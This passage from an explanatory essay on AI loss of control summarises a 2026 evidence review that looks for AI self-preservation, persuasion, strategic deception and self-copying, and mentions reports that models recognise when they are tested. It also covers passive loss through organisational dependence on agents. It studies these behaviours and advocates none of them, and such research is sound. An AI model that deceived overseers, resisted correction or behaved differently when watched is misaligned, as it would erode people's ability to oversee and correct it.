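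Slow adoption seems more likely in hospitals than at AI companies. At Anthropic, Claude was writing most of the merged code within about 15 months of Claude Code's first release. Software is unusually easy to automate, so this doesn't show that other industries will move as fast. But mistakes at AI companies could affect every later model.

Institutions also need information that someone can understand. Drug regulators rely on trial results, and air accident investigators rely on flight recorders. They can manage without a complete explanation because they know how to judge this evidence. Institutions can probably govern agents in the same way if companies measure outcomes, keep readable records and limit what the agents may do. The argument that unread records lead to loss of control is strongest where companies do none of these things.

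### The October 2026 evidence review

The most systematic recent review of the evidence, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), covers only active loss of control. The researchers searched 19 studies of AI systems for evidence of eight properties that could help a system escape human control, including self-preservation, persuasion, strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the right property and covered it fully, and whether its results would apply outside the laboratory.

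They concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Six properties received the same rating. The evidence on copying was contradictory, and the evidence on situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned against it. No study scored highly on whether its results would apply in real use.

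The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, so the verdict doesn't reflect what newer models can do. The finding on situational awareness already looks doubtful, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models regularly recognise when they are being tested.

Uuk and colleagues exclude passive cases because a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. The exclusion, which they list as a limitation, is sensible for a study of the most irreversible outcomes, but it means their conclusion can't be used to judge whether passive loss is likely.

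All eight properties belong to AI systems, but passive loss depends heavily on people and organisations. The retailer could be unable to do without a model even if the model had no tendency to preserve itself or deceive anyone. To assess that risk, researchers would need to measure how many important decisions nobody examines, how quickly staff lose the skills to make them, and how much it would cost to switch the agents off. The experiments on approval and skill loss cover parts of this, but they didn't follow organisations long enough to show whether those organisations could still work without AI.
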